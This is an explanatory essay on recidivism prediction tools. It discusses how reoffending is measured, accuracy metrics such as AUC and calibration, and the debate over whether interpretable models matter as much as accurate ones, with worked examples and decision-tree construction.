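# Why interpretability matters as much as accuracy in recidivism prediction

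## Recidivism prediction: who uses it and how it is judged

Recidivism prediction means estimating how likely a person with a criminal charge or record is to offend again. Researchers in criminal justice, psychology and law have worked on it for almost a hundred years, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) note in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*. Police officers, judges, parole boards and prison staff in many countries now consult risk assessment tools, which are fixed procedures that turn facts about a person (age, past convictions, the present charge) into an estimate or category of risk. Few of these users have any training in building predictive models, so some researchers argue that a recidivism model must be understandable as well as accurate. Weighing that argument requires knowing what the models predict, which decisions depend on them, and what "accurate"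 means when most people in a group do not reoffend.

### What the models predict

Researchers measure reoffending from police, court and prison records because they cannot observe it directly. They count a person as a recidivist when those records show a new arrest, charge, conviction or return to prison within a set period.

The recidivism rate depends heavily on whether researchers count arrests, convictions or returns to prison. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, in *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021), followed former prisoners in the United States for five years and found that police arrested 71% of them and 46% went back to prison. *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022), by a committee of the National Academies, puts the share with a new conviction at 54%. The rate rises with longer follow-up. Among people who left prison in 24 states in 2008, the Bureau found that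 police arrested 66% within three years and 82% within ten. The rate also depends on how researchers choose the group, because people who go in and out of prison often are over-represented among those leaving in any one year. In 17 states, an average of 46% of such a release group returned within five years, compared with 27% when researchers counted every individual who had been in prison during a longer period.

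Return to prison is a particularly awkward measure of recidivism because a parole officer can send someone back for a technical violation, such as missing a meeting or failing a drug test, which need not involve a crime. Yet the label "technical violation" often covers real offences too. The National Academies committee cites an analysis of more than 265,000 violations in California in 2003–04, 65% of which involved alleged breaches of the penal code. It also cites work by David Harding and colleagues, who found that imprisonment had no effect on later reconviction but did affect later reimprisonment, a difference they traced to technical violations.

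Arrest is closer to the offence, and many American tools predict it. But police make an arrest for only some of the crimes they know about. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined violent incidents with one offender and one victim in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. On average across the states, police made an arrest in 73% of murders, 63% of aggravated assaults, 35% of robberies and 29% of rapes. The true rates are probably lower, since the data leave out unreported crimes. A model trained on arrests will therefore understate the risk of a new offence most severely for people whose crimes seldom lead to arrest, such as sex offenders.

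Arrest rates also vary by place. For simple assault, the least serious offence in the data, the arrest rate was 26% in Memphis and 54% in Nashville, two cities in the same state. If two men, one in each city, are equally violent, the man in Nashville is about twice as likely to enter the data as a recidivist, and a model that learns from those data will tend to rate people like him as more dangerous. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) corrects for this by dividing the number of arrests by the arrest rate, so that 26 arrests in Memphis and 54 in Nashville both imply 100 assaults. The arrest rates are hard to find, however. The study took them from national surveys of crime victims and drug use, which can give an average for a demographic group but cannot show what one person did.

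These distortions also vary by race, though not always in the expected direction. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police actively look for. In their own data, however, white offenders were arrested at higher rates than Black offenders for robbery and assault, largely because police agencies with larger shares of Black offenders made fewer arrests overall. The gap was small for rape and murder.

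A conviction is a stricter test than an arrest because a court has found the person guilty. In that study, Wang and colleagues counted a new charge only if it ended in conviction. But a conviction still depends on an earlier arrest, and on prosecutors and plea bargains. The National Academies committee calls recidivism "an imprecise proxy at best" for a return to crime. Every accuracy figure for these tools has the same problem, because it measures how well predictions agree with official records.

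### Who decides, and about what

The police usually make the first decision. After a domestic violence call, officers in several countries fill in a checklist that helps them decide which victims need protection soonest. In many places officers also decide whether an arrested person goes home on bail or waits in a cell for a court hearing. Durham Constabulary in England used a statistical tool called HART to help custody officers choose whom to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution.

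In the United States, a judge or magistrate decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and must assess whether the defendant is likely to return to court and stay out of trouble until then. Several jurisdictions introduced risk assessment tools at this stage to replace cash bail, which critics consider unfair to poor defendants.

Judges sometimes see a risk score at sentencing too, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) describe in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. Wang and colleagues consider this a minor use, because a common principle of American criminal justice is that people should be punished for what they have done, not for what they might do. Scores matter more in parole, where a board has to look years ahead to decide whether to release a prisoner early. Probation services use them to decide how closely to supervise someone.

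Prison staff also assign each person in their custody to a security level. To do this, they generally predict misconduct or violence inside the prison rather than recidivism, though the methods are much the same.

A tool that works well for one of these decisions may be poor at another, because the populations, periods and outcomes differ. Performance can also vary by location. Wang and colleagues built models on data from Broward County in Florida and from Kentucky, and found that a model from one place tended to do worse in the other.

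### Judgement and formulas

For most of the history of criminal justice, the decision-maker read the file, perhaps met the person, and formed an opinion. Researchers call this unaided clinical judgement, even when the decision-maker isn't a clinician. In structured professional judgement, the assessor rates each risk factor on a list drawn from research, then decides, without adding up a total, whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high. The HCR-20, a 20-item guide to assessing the risk of violence, is one example. In actuarial prediction, a formula combines the facts about a person, so the same facts always produce the same score.

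The sociologist Ernest Burgess published an early actuarial method in 1928. He used 21 facts about each of 3,000 men on parole in Illinois and gave one point for every favourable fact. In 1996 the psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl reviewed 136 comparisons of formulas with human judgement, from medicine and psychology as well as criminal justice. They found the formula clearly better in 64, about equal in 64, and worse in 8.

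This is good evidence for formulas in general, though it does not vouch for any particular product. Four tools come up repeatedly in the research:

- COMPAS is a commercial tool that courts and corrections agencies in Florida, Wisconsin and other US states have used; its owner does not publish the full formula, and its fairness has been in dispute since Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, reported racial bias in its errors.
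- The Public Safety Assessment, which judges in New Jersey, Kentucky and elsewhere consult before trial, is a public table of points that fits on a page.
- The Offender Group Reconviction Scale, or OGRS, gives probation staff in England and Wales a probability of reconviction based mainly on age, sex and criminal record.
- RisCanvi is the tool of the Catalan prison system, where staff use it to assess prisoners for several risks, including violence in prison and violent reoffending after release.

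Cofone and Khern-am-nuai put the accuracy of COMPAS at around 65%, about the same as that of people with no expertise in criminal justice. This may be damning, but a percentage of correct predictions is hard to interpret on its own.

### Measuring accuracy

Take an invented group of 1,000 people, of whom 80 reoffend within a year. The base rate, the share of the whole group that reoffends, is 8%. A tool flags 240 people as high risk, with these results:

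| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 56 | 184 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 24 | 736 | 760 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of reoffenders whom the tool had flagged, which is 56 out of 80, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had flagged, which is 184 out of 920, or 20%. Someone wrongly flagged may needlessly spend months in jail, while a missed reoffender may injure someone else.

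Overall accuracy counts all errors together. The tool is right about 56 people it flagged and 736 it did not, so its accuracy is 79.2%. A rule that predicts that no one reoffends would be right about all 920 people who do not reoffend and wrong about the 80 who do, making it 92% accurate. But its true positive rate would be zero, and it would be useless because it would never identify anyone who needs watching or any victim who needs help.

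This is the effect of class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than the other. It causes problems in building models as well as in judging them. A procedure designed only to minimise the number of mistakes will do better by flagging nobody than by flagging the 240 people in the table, because 184 of those flags are wrong and only 56 are right. Analysts can counter this by giving a missed reoffender more weight than a false alarm, but somebody has to decide how much more, and that cannot be determined statistically.

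Accuracy can also mislead when most people are arrested again. Within five years, police had arrested 71% of the prisoners released in 2012, so a rule that predicted an arrest for everyone would have been 71% accurate.

Most tools produce a range of scores, and an agency chooses the threshold above which a person counts as high risk. Suppose the agency in the example raises its threshold so that the tool flags only 100 people, of whom 32 reoffend. Accuracy rises to 88.4% and the false positive rate drops to about 7%, but the true positive rate falls to 40%, so the tool now misses 48 of the 80 reoffenders, up from 24. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on what the agency uses the flag for.

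To compare tools without choosing a threshold, researchers generally use the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The tool in the table has only two scores, flagged and not flagged. Pairing each of the 80 reoffenders with each of the 920 others gives 73,600 pairs. Only the reoffender is flagged in 41,216 of them (56 × 736), only the other person is flagged in 4,416 (24 × 184), and the remaining 27,968 are ties. Adding half the ties to the first group gives an AUC of (41,216 + 13,984) ÷ 73,600, or 0.75. The rule that no one reoffends makes every pair a tie, so its AUC is only 0.5 even though its accuracy is 92%.

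AUC measures how well a tool ranks people by risk, not whether its predicted risks are correct. Calibration is how closely those predictions match the reoffending rates of the people who receive them. In the table, 56 of the 240 flagged people (23%) reoffended, compared with 3% of those not flagged. A tool that assigned risks of 23% and 3% to the two groups would be well calibrated. If it assigned 60% and 10% instead, its AUC would still be 0.75, but a judge who took the numbers at face value would badly overestimate the risk of reoffending.

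In this example, more than three in four flags are wrong, even though the tool catches 70% of reoffenders, because the base rate is low. A user without statistical training could easily miss this. In a group where 40% reoffend, a tool with the same true and false positive rates would flag 400 people in 1,000, and 280 of them (70%) would reoffend. The meaning of "high risk" can therefore change greatly when an agency moves a tool from one population to another.

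### Michigan's prison classification pilot

On 1 December 2026 the Michigan Department of Corrections began testing a new classification system in selected men's prisons. The department developed it with Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states. The system estimates the risk of violence in prison rather than recidivism, but the consequences for prisoners are serious. The department holds about 32,000 people at four general security levels, and a person's level affects how freely they can move around and what training or education they can get.

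The department expects the system to improve its ability to predict violence by "approximately 30%", according to the announcement local radio station WHMI carried in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*. Cartwright (2026) points out in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the department did not explain in the announcement how it arrived at the figure.

Without that explanation, a 30% improvement could mean several things. If the old system flagged 50% of the prisoners who later became violent, the new one might flag 65%, possibly with more false positives. If the 30% refers to AUC and the old value was 0.65, the new value would be about 0.85, which would be remarkable. If it applies only to the margin above 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, the new AUC would be just under 0.70, a useful but ordinary gain.

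The press has already changed the figure's meaning. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) describes the aim as a 30% reduction in the risk of violence itself. Better prediction does not guarantee that reduction, because staff would have to act on the predictions and their actions would have to reduce violence.

Early coverage also disagreed about what kind of system this is. Knutsson (2026) reports in *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?* that it is a rules-based algorithm and that, according to Recidiviz, it does not use AI to classify prisoners. Rules can be easier to follow than a complicated statistical model if people can see them. When Cartwright wrote in early November, the department's announcement did not specify which facts about a prisoner the system uses or whether staff can override the result.

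## What interpretability means and the argument for ranking it with accuracy

Even public rules are hard to follow if there are too many to work through. Researchers describe models that people can follow as "interpretable", "transparent" or "explainable", often without defining the terms. Transparent algorithms and explainable AI do different jobs, but *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of recidivism models, suggests using one or the other as though they were interchangeable. It is hard to judge whether interpretability matters as much as accuracy without first distinguishing between them.

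### Four properties

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that no single definition of interpretability can fit every field (Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). In recidivism prediction, people usually mean one of four things:

- The formula is public. Anyone can look up which facts the model uses and how it combines them. Such a model is transparent.
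- A person can work through the model by hand, going from the facts of a case to the prediction in a reasonable time. Such a model is interpretable, in the sense this term has from here on.
- The model has few inputs, a property researchers call sparsity. Rudin considers it a useful measure for data in tables, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.
- Someone can explain the prediction afterwards, using a second method that might, for example, list the facts that mattered most. This is a post-hoc explanation, and it leaves the model itself unchanged.

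A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a simple formula is still a black box to everyone but its owner if it is secret. The formula behind FOTRES, a tool for assessing violent and sex offenders in Switzerland and Germany, is secret but may be quite simple. An assessor rates a selection of its 175 items from 0 to 4, and a web application turns the ratings into a risk category without showing the calculation. Räz (2022), in *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, distinguishes two obstacles to understanding a tool: people may have no access to it, or they may be unable to grasp it. The known obstacle with FOTRES is access, since nothing suggests that the algorithm is especially complex. The COMPAS formula is also secret. Räz, relying on its developers' description, calls its general recidivism score a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs), but it seems nonlinear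 to Rudin. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the formula.

Publishing a random forest would give people access to the model, but it would still be hard to understand. With 500 trees and ten questions per tree, a clerk would have to answer 5,000 questions about a defendant and average 500 results. Even then, the clerk would not know how the defendant's age had affected the prediction because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the same fact can appear in many trees and interact with other facts in each.

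A model with few inputs can still be hard to follow. Wijenayake, Graham and Christen (2018), in *A Decision Tree Approach to Predicting Recidivism in Domestic Violence*, grew decision trees with more than 4,000 nodes (questions and end points) from only 11 facts about each offender. They consider such trees uninterpretable. That is true of the tree as a whole, but less clearly true of a single prediction. A tree of that size has about 2,000 end points, and if its branches were evenly balanced, an officer would reach one after about 11 questions. The officer could therefore trace how the tree classified one man, but a legislator would struggle to work out how it treats young offenders in general.

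Researchers disagree more about whether logistic regression is interpretable than they do about any other method. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a starting value, and converts the total into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total)). Wijenayake and colleagues say it is not easy to interpret. Rudin lists it among the "much simpler classifiers" that can replace black boxes. Wang and colleagues classified two versions of it as non-interpretable because they can have too many terms, though one version produced a short formula with their Florida data and a long one with their Kentucky data.

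The disagreement over whether logistic regression is interpretable is mostly about the number of inputs and the difficulty of the arithmetic. One of the interpretable models that Wang and colleagues built for Broward County is a logistic formula with only three inputs and whole-number weights. It gives one point each for being 31 or younger, having at least four prior misdemeanour charges, and having had a charge in the last three years. The formula subtracts 2 from the number of points and converts the result into an estimated risk of a new charge within two years, which is 12% for no points, 27% for one, 50% for two and 73% for three. A 25-year-old whose only earlier charge was for a misdemeanour last year has two points and an estimated risk of 50%. A logistic regression with 40 inputs and weights such as 0.0317 works in the same way, but few judges would calculate it by hand.

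### The 2018 claim

Wijenayake and colleagues wanted to predict which convicted domestic violence offenders in New South Wales would offend again. They wrote that "interpretability is as important as high predictive accuracy" in fields like crime prediction, because uninterpretable predictions would not be "informative and actionable" for people who are not experts in prediction, such as criminologists, lawmakers and police forces. In their conclusion, they limited the claim to tools for non-technical users, which excludes tools that only statisticians use. They stated the claim as a belief and did not test it on users.

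The argument behind it needs four premises:

1. A prediction takes effect only through a decision by someone who is not an expert in prediction.
2. That person can use the prediction well only by seeing how the model reached it.
3. Only an interpretable model shows this. A post-hoc explanation does not.
4. An interpretable model costs little accuracy.

The premise about non-expert decisions is true of most tools that police, courts and parole boards use. *Linking Prediction and Prevention* (Ridgeway, 2013) makes the general point that success depends on the prediction, the prevention effort, and the link between them. The premise fails where an agency ties the outcome directly to the score, for instance by refusing bail to everyone above a threshold. Then no officer interprets the score, and the people who most need to understand the model are the officials who set the threshold and the defendants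 it affects.

It is much less certain that people must see how a model works to use it well. The National Institute of Justice's *The Pitfalls of Prediction* (2013), an article for US police agencies, compares a predictive model to a watch, which people expect to tell the right time even if they don't understand the mechanism. The argument could rely on the weaker premise that people use a prediction better when they can follow it, but interpretability would then be helpful rather than necessary, and other considerations could outweigh it. Both premises are about how people behave, so they need to be tested in experiments with users.

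Rudin supports the premise about post-hoc explanations by arguing that an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, so any explanation that does not replace it must sometimes be wrong. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues instead that even an approximate explanation can improve a user's working understanding of a black box and help a clinician justify a decision.

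The National Institute of Justice says there is often a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, and Wijenayake and colleagues agree. Rudin calls it a myth that such a trade-off must exist, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. If there is no trade-off, an agency can choose a model that is both interpretable and as accurate as any other, without deciding how important each property is. The claim that interpretability matters as much as accuracy therefore affects the choice only when an agency must give up some of one to get more of the other. People who argue both that the two matter equally and that interpretable models are just as accurate need only the second claim to justify choosing an interpretable model, plus the modest assumption that understanding a model does no harm.

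### Three readings of "as important as"

Suppose a police force must choose between three models. A random forest has an AUC of 0.74, a 20-item points table has 0.72, and a decision tree with four leaves has 0.66. Officers can follow the table and the tree but not the forest.

If interpretability is a minimum requirement, the force rejects the forest and takes the more accurate of the other two, the points table. This reading fits the reason Wijenayake and colleagues give, because the forest's extra accuracy cannot help victims if officers cannot act on predictions they do not understand. Accuracy is a minimum requirement too, because a tree that officers understand perfectly is useless if it predicts no better than chance. The two properties are equally important in the sense that a model needs both to be useful.

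The force could instead weigh interpretability against accuracy and give up some accuracy for a model that is easier to follow. It might choose any of the three, depending on how much accuracy it is willing to give up. The equal weights that "as important as" suggests have no clear meaning, because accuracy has a scale and interpretability has none. Someone would have to decide whether moving from 20 items to four leaves is worth losing 0.06 in AUC. Wijenayake and colleagues took this approach. They grew a series of trees with fewer and fewer inputs, recorded the size and accuracy of each, and left the choice of tree to depend on the application. The National Institute of Justice also treats interpretability and accuracy as a trade. It says interpretability is sometimes more important than better prediction, but a more transparent model might not be worthwhile if it is worse at predicting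 when and where a retaliatory gang shooting will happen.

On the weakest reading, interpretability is only a tie-breaker between equally accurate models. The force would then choose the forest, unless the difference between 0.74 and 0.72 is within the margin of error. This position is the easiest to defend, but it ranks interpretability below accuracy, so it is not what the 2018 study claimed. Rudin's position is similar but adds a burden of proof. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) say she holds that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without first showing that no interpretable model can match it.

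### What users gain from following a model

A person who can follow a model can check whether its inputs are correct. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, which people type in. Rudin calculates that if 1% of the entries were wrong, more than half of all questionnaires would contain at least one error. If errors are independent, the share is about 73% for 130 entries (1 − 0.99^130) and 3% for the three inputs in the Broward table. Rudin also reports that such errors have sometimes determined who got bail.

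Part of this benefit comes from having few inputs rather than from a calculation people can follow. Each error matters more in a small model: one wrong point on the Broward table can raise a person's estimated risk from 27% to 50%. But a defence lawyer can find that mistake by comparing three lines with the court record, and can immediately show how much it changed the estimate. When a secret formula uses 130 answers, a lawyer who finds a wrong one may be unable to tell whether it changed the score.

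Users of an interpretable model can also adjust for facts that it lacks. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) used records of 33,796 people who left prison in 15 US states in 1994, but had to leave out drug treatment because fewer than 14% of the prisoners had a valid entry for it. A judge may well know that the defendant has just finished a treatment programme. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a points table adds four points for past drug arrests, and the judge might take off three for the treatment. The existing points give the judge a sense of scale, though the three points are still a guess. If a black box gave a score of 7 out of 10, the judge would not know whether treatment should bring it down to 6 or to 3, or whether the model had already counted it. Rudin points to COMPAS as a real case of this confusion. It takes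 no account of how serious the current offence is, and judges are supposed to allow for this themselves, but many may not know that it is missing.

The public seems to want people to make such adjustments. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States about automated decisions in four settings, including prison sentencing. In three of the four, participants significantly preferred a human decision-maker, and they valued human judgement for its grasp of context and of factors that are hard to quantify. This is evidence about what people find acceptable, not about whether human adjustments improve predictions.

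A third benefit is that people may be more willing to use an interpretable tool. A National Institute of Justice article warns against "a sophisticated system that predicts better but sits on a shelf". In its example, researchers gave the Los Angeles Police Department a points table that predicted which applicants would join, based on a background questionnaire, education and place of residence. An applicant with 22 points had a 20% chance of joining, and one with the maximum of 35 had a 43% chance. The recruiting team used the table but, according to the article, would probably have ignored a more complicated model.

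That last step is a guess, and there is evidence against it, because agencies do adopt black boxes. The same article mentions that a team working with Philadelphia's probation department chose random forests to identify people at high risk of violent crime. According to *Psychological AI*, US courts have consulted COMPAS for more than a million defendants. But a judge can receive a score and disregard it. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. It is more common when users find the algorithm opaque, and when they are experts in the subject, as judges and experienced officers would be.

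### Is proven reliability enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy is enough, at least in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not fully know why lithium stabilises mood. They rely on these drugs because tests have shown that the drugs help. London concludes that a black box with good test results deserves the same trust, and that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" because less accurate diagnoses lead to deaths. He thinks regulators should approve each system only for the tasks on which it has proved reliable.

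London also warns that an interpretable model can mislead people into treating a pattern as a cause. The National Institute of Justice, for example, randomly split the records of 16,000 school students in half and grew a decision tree from each half to predict who would drop out. One tree suggested that discipline problems mattered most and the other that grades did, yet the two were equally accurate. A head teacher who saw only one tree might have set up the wrong programme.

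Hatherley and colleagues reply that a diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor understands it, believes it and acts on it sensibly, so a less accurate system that doctors can interpret may do more good. This applies at least as well to a risk score, which, unlike aspirin, has an effect only through the person who reads it, in this case the judge. Checking the scores against later arrests is therefore only a first step, and the equivalent of a drug trial would compare the decisions judges make with and without the tool.

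The public may also see medicine as a special case. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which members of citizens' juries were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other settings. This may be because patients take drugs for their own benefit, whereas defendants may go to jail for the benefit of others and have good reason to ask why.

Many recidivism tools would fail London's own test, too. Authorities in Switzerland's German-speaking cantons must use FOTRES for high-risk offenders. When Räz reviewed the evidence, only one study had measured how well the tool predicts reoffending. That study tested an earlier version on 109 men from a single prison, and some of its authors had helped to develop the tool. Räz also cites a survey which found that tools appeared about twice as accurate when their own designers evaluated them. This does not refute London,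 who would want such a tool tested properly before anyone relied on it. Until then, users can't see how FOTRES works and have no proof that it does.

### Victims and jail time

If a simpler model is less accurate, its extra errors will harm some people. The hypothetical tool from the previous section flagged 70% of the 80 reoffenders in a group of 1,000 and missed 24. A simpler tool that flagged 65% of them, with the same false positive rate, would miss 28. In a state that handles 50,000 such cases a year, this would mean 200 more missed reoffenders, some of them violent.

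Economists have studied these stakes most closely in bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared an algorithm's predictions with judges' decisions. The comparison is difficult because nobody knows whether a defendant whom the judge jailed would have committed a crime if released, as the algorithm might have recommended. They argue that better predictions could reduce crime without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people in jail without increasing crime.

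These gains are a reason to use a good model, but not necessarily a black box. An interpretable model might capture most of the same improvement. The study compared an algorithm with judges, so it doesn't settle how much would be lost, which is the question the premise about accuracy addresses. The gains also wouldn't follow automatically, because judges can apply a tool unevenly. Wang and colleagues cite research by Megan Stevenson on Kentucky, where judges in different counties responded differently to the Public Safety Assessment, even though it is interpretable. White defendants seemed to benefit more than Black defendants across the state, but releases rose by similar amounts for both groups within the same county.

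A harder objection to answer comes from the working paper that preceded the article, for which Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) also trained an algorithm to predict what judges would decide. They concluded that judges respond to "noise" as if it were useful information. The predicted decisions were better than the judges' actual ones, even though the algorithm lacked whatever the judges had learned from seeing the defendant, so that extra information seems to have done more harm than good. If so, encouraging judges to adjust a score with facts from outside the database could make decisions worse.

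The best defence of such adjustments is that a points table lets an agency limit and check them. The agency could restrict a judge to three points either way, require a written reason, and check a year later whether the adjusted scores had predicted better than the original ones. It could not do this with an impression that a judge forms in the courtroom and never records. It is unclear whether judges' adjustments would make predictions more accurate under such a rule, so an agency that adopts it should be ready to withdraw it.

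### Simplicity and inequity

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) use a formal model to argue that simplicity and equity are fundamentally inconsistent. They conclude that simplifying a model turns a group's disadvantage into bias against that group. They apply the result to any process that produces simple models, including the way people form stereotypes.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Everyone in it has two prior convictions, and half are from group A and half from group B. Their risk of reoffending depends only on whether they have a job, and fewer people in group B have one.

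| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a job | 80% | 40% |
| Risk with a job | 20% | 20% |
| Risk without a job | 40% | 40% |
| Average risk | 24% | 32% |

A model that includes employment does not need group membership, because people with jobs have the same risk in both groups. If the agency drops employment to keep the model short, everyone in the table receives the overall average, 28%. Group membership now helps predict risk, since the average is 24% in group A and 32% in group B, so an agency that wants accuracy has a reason to use it or a stand-in such as neighbourhood. If it does, a member of group B with a job gets a score of 32%, although the true risk is 20%, and a member of group A without a job gets 24%, although the true risk is 40%. Group B's lower employment raises the scores of all its members, including those who have jobs.

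An agency can refuse to use group membership or stand-ins for it, which removes the bias against group B in this example but leaves the score too high for everyone with a job. It should also ask whether a more complicated model would do better. The 1994 prison records that Zeng and colleagues used contained no employment history, so a random forest trained on them could not have used it directly either, though it might well have picked up stand-ins for it without anyone noticing. With a short points table, a judge can at least see that employment is missing and ask about it.

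An agency can also detect this problem by comparing each group's scores with its actual reoffending rate. In the example, everyone has a score of 28%, but 24% of group A and 32% of group B reoffend, so the model is badly calibrated for each group. Wang and colleagues checked two interpretable models in Kentucky this way and found them approximately calibrated for Black and white defendants and for men and women, though the results were less consistent for people whose race was recorded as "Other". The Public Safety Assessment's score for new criminal activity failed the check at its higher values. Because short models can pass or fail, an agency has to test the one it intends to use on its own population.

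## How a decision tree reaches a prediction and why it resembles clinical judgement

Wijenayake and colleagues used decision trees in their domestic violence study because people can read a small tree without training in statistics. The reader starts at the top, answers a question about the offender, follows the matching branch to the next question, and continues until reaching a leaf, which gives the prediction. Building the tree requires a computer and past cases with known outcomes.

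### How a computer grows a tree

In a hypothetical group of 200 people, 100 reoffended and 100 did not. The computer starts with all 200 in one group and looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the reoffenders from the rest. The question could be whether a person has at least one prior conviction, at least two, and so on, or whether they are above a certain age, with a possible cut-off at every birthday. The computer tries every such question and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed.

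A common measure of how mixed a group is, Gini impurity, depends only on p, the share of the group that reoffended:

G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

Gini impurity is the chance that two people picked at random from a group have different outcomes, when the same person can be picked twice. It is 0 when everyone in the group has the same outcome and 0.5, its maximum, when the group is evenly split, as the 200 people are at the start.

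Suppose 90 of the 200 had been in prison before, and 60 of those 90 reoffended. Their impurity is 2 × 0.667 × 0.333, or 0.444. Of the 110 who had not been in prison, 40 reoffended, so their impurity is 2 × 0.364 × 0.636, or 0.463. The average, weighted by the size of each group, is (90 × 0.444 + 110 × 0.463) ÷ 200, or about 0.455. The question about prison has therefore reduced impurity from 0.500 to 0.455. The computer compares this with the result for every other question, including these two:

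| Question | Yes: reoffended / did not | No: reoffended / did not | Impurity after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Been in prison before? | 60 / 30 | 40 / 70 | 0.455 |
| Three or more prior convictions? | 59 / 30 | 41 / 70 | 0.457 |
| Under 30? | 55 / 40 | 45 / 60 | 0.489 |

The question about prison wins and goes at the top of the tree. The computer then treats each of the two groups as a fresh problem and searches for the best question again. The two groups often need different questions. Here, age works best for people who have been in prison, and the number of convictions works best for everyone else. The result fits on an index card:

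1. Has the person been in prison before? If yes, go to question 2. If no, go to question 3.
2. Is the person under 30? If yes, 80% of such people reoffended (40 of 50). If no, 50% did (20 of 40).
3. Does the person have three or more prior convictions? If yes, 67% of such people reoffended (20 of 30). If no, 25% did (20 of 80).

The computer could keep splitting groups until everyone in each leaf had the same outcome, but many leaves would then hold only one or two people. The questions would reflect chance patterns in these 200 cases, so the tree would predict poorly for anyone else, which is called overfitting. Wijenayake and colleagues describe the usual safeguard: stop splitting a group once it reaches a minimum size.

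A leaf can give either a risk, such as 80%, or a label, usually the more common outcome among its members. The risks apply only to populations with the same base rate as the training data. Analysts often train a tree on equal numbers of reoffenders and others, as in this example, even when far fewer than half of the real population reoffend. In a population of 1,000 with a base rate of 8%, the "80%" leaf would contain 40% of the 80 reoffenders and 10% of the 920 others. With 32 reoffenders among 124 people, the true risk would be 26%, and an officer who relied on the 80% printed on the card would overestimate it about threefold.

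### Asking only what the last answer makes relevant

A points table requires the user to answer every question about each person and add up the results, while the tree above requires at most two of the three answers. Wijenayake and colleagues cite research by Neuilly and colleagues, who compared trees with logistic regression on 320 people released from prison in New Jersey after serving sentences for homicide. According to Wijenayake and colleagues, trees imitated clinical decisions more closely, people could turn the drawings into questionnaires, and the error rates were slightly lower. However, Zeng and colleagues list the same research as a use of random forests. A forest can't be printed as a questionnaire, and if the lower error rates came from one, they are little evidence of how accurate a single tree is.

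The fullest case for trees as a clinical tool comes from the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which followed psychiatric patients in the United States after they left hospital. In *A classification tree approach to the development of actuarial violence risk assessment*, Steadman, Silver and colleagues (2000) observed that clinicians largely ignored statistical tools in daily practice, and attributed this to how most of those tools worked. A regression formula gives each fact a fixed weight, whereas a clinician decides what to ask next, and how to interpret the answer, based on what the patient has already said. A tree has the same structure. It can also represent several different routes to violence, since a fact that matters on one branch need not appear on another.

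In *Developing a clinically useful actuarial tool for assessing violence risk*, Monahan, Steadman and colleagues (2000) built a version that used only information a hospital could easily get. They interviewed 939 patients aged 18 to 40 in three cities and recorded 106 facts about each. They then collected reports of violence over the 20 weeks after discharge from the patients, from someone who knew each patient well, and from arrest and hospital records. This measures violence much better than arrests alone. During those 20 weeks, 18.7% of the patients were violent.

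The researchers set two thresholds instead of one. A group counted as low risk if fewer than 9% of its members were violent, about half the average rate, and as high risk if more than 37% were, about twice the average. The computer grew a tree, using a statistical test of association instead of Gini impurity, and removed the patients it could classify as low or high risk. It then grew a new tree for the remaining patients and repeated the process until it could classify no more. They called the result an iterative classification tree.

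| Category | Patients | Violent within 20 weeks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 478 | 22 | 5% |
| Unclassified | 257 | 62 | 24% |
| High risk | 204 | 92 | 45% |

Monahan and colleagues describe how a clinician would use the tree. The clinician first asks how serious the patient's past arrests were. If one was for a violent crime, the clinician asks about recent fantasies of violence. A patient who reports them goes into a group of whom 53% were violent. If the patient denies them, the clinician checks for a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and a patient who has one goes into a low-risk group, of whom about 7% were violent. Many people would expect the diagnosis to indicate a higher risk. Because the branch is visible, a clinician who doubts it can look up the evidence, which includes other studies with similar findings.

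The tree's AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.82 for a version that drew on all 134 facts the study had collected, some of them slow or difficult to obtain. But Monahan and colleagues built and tested the tree on the same 939 patients. They didn't hold any back for a separate test because they thought this would waste data, and they estimated the uncertainty by resampling the patients 1,000 times.

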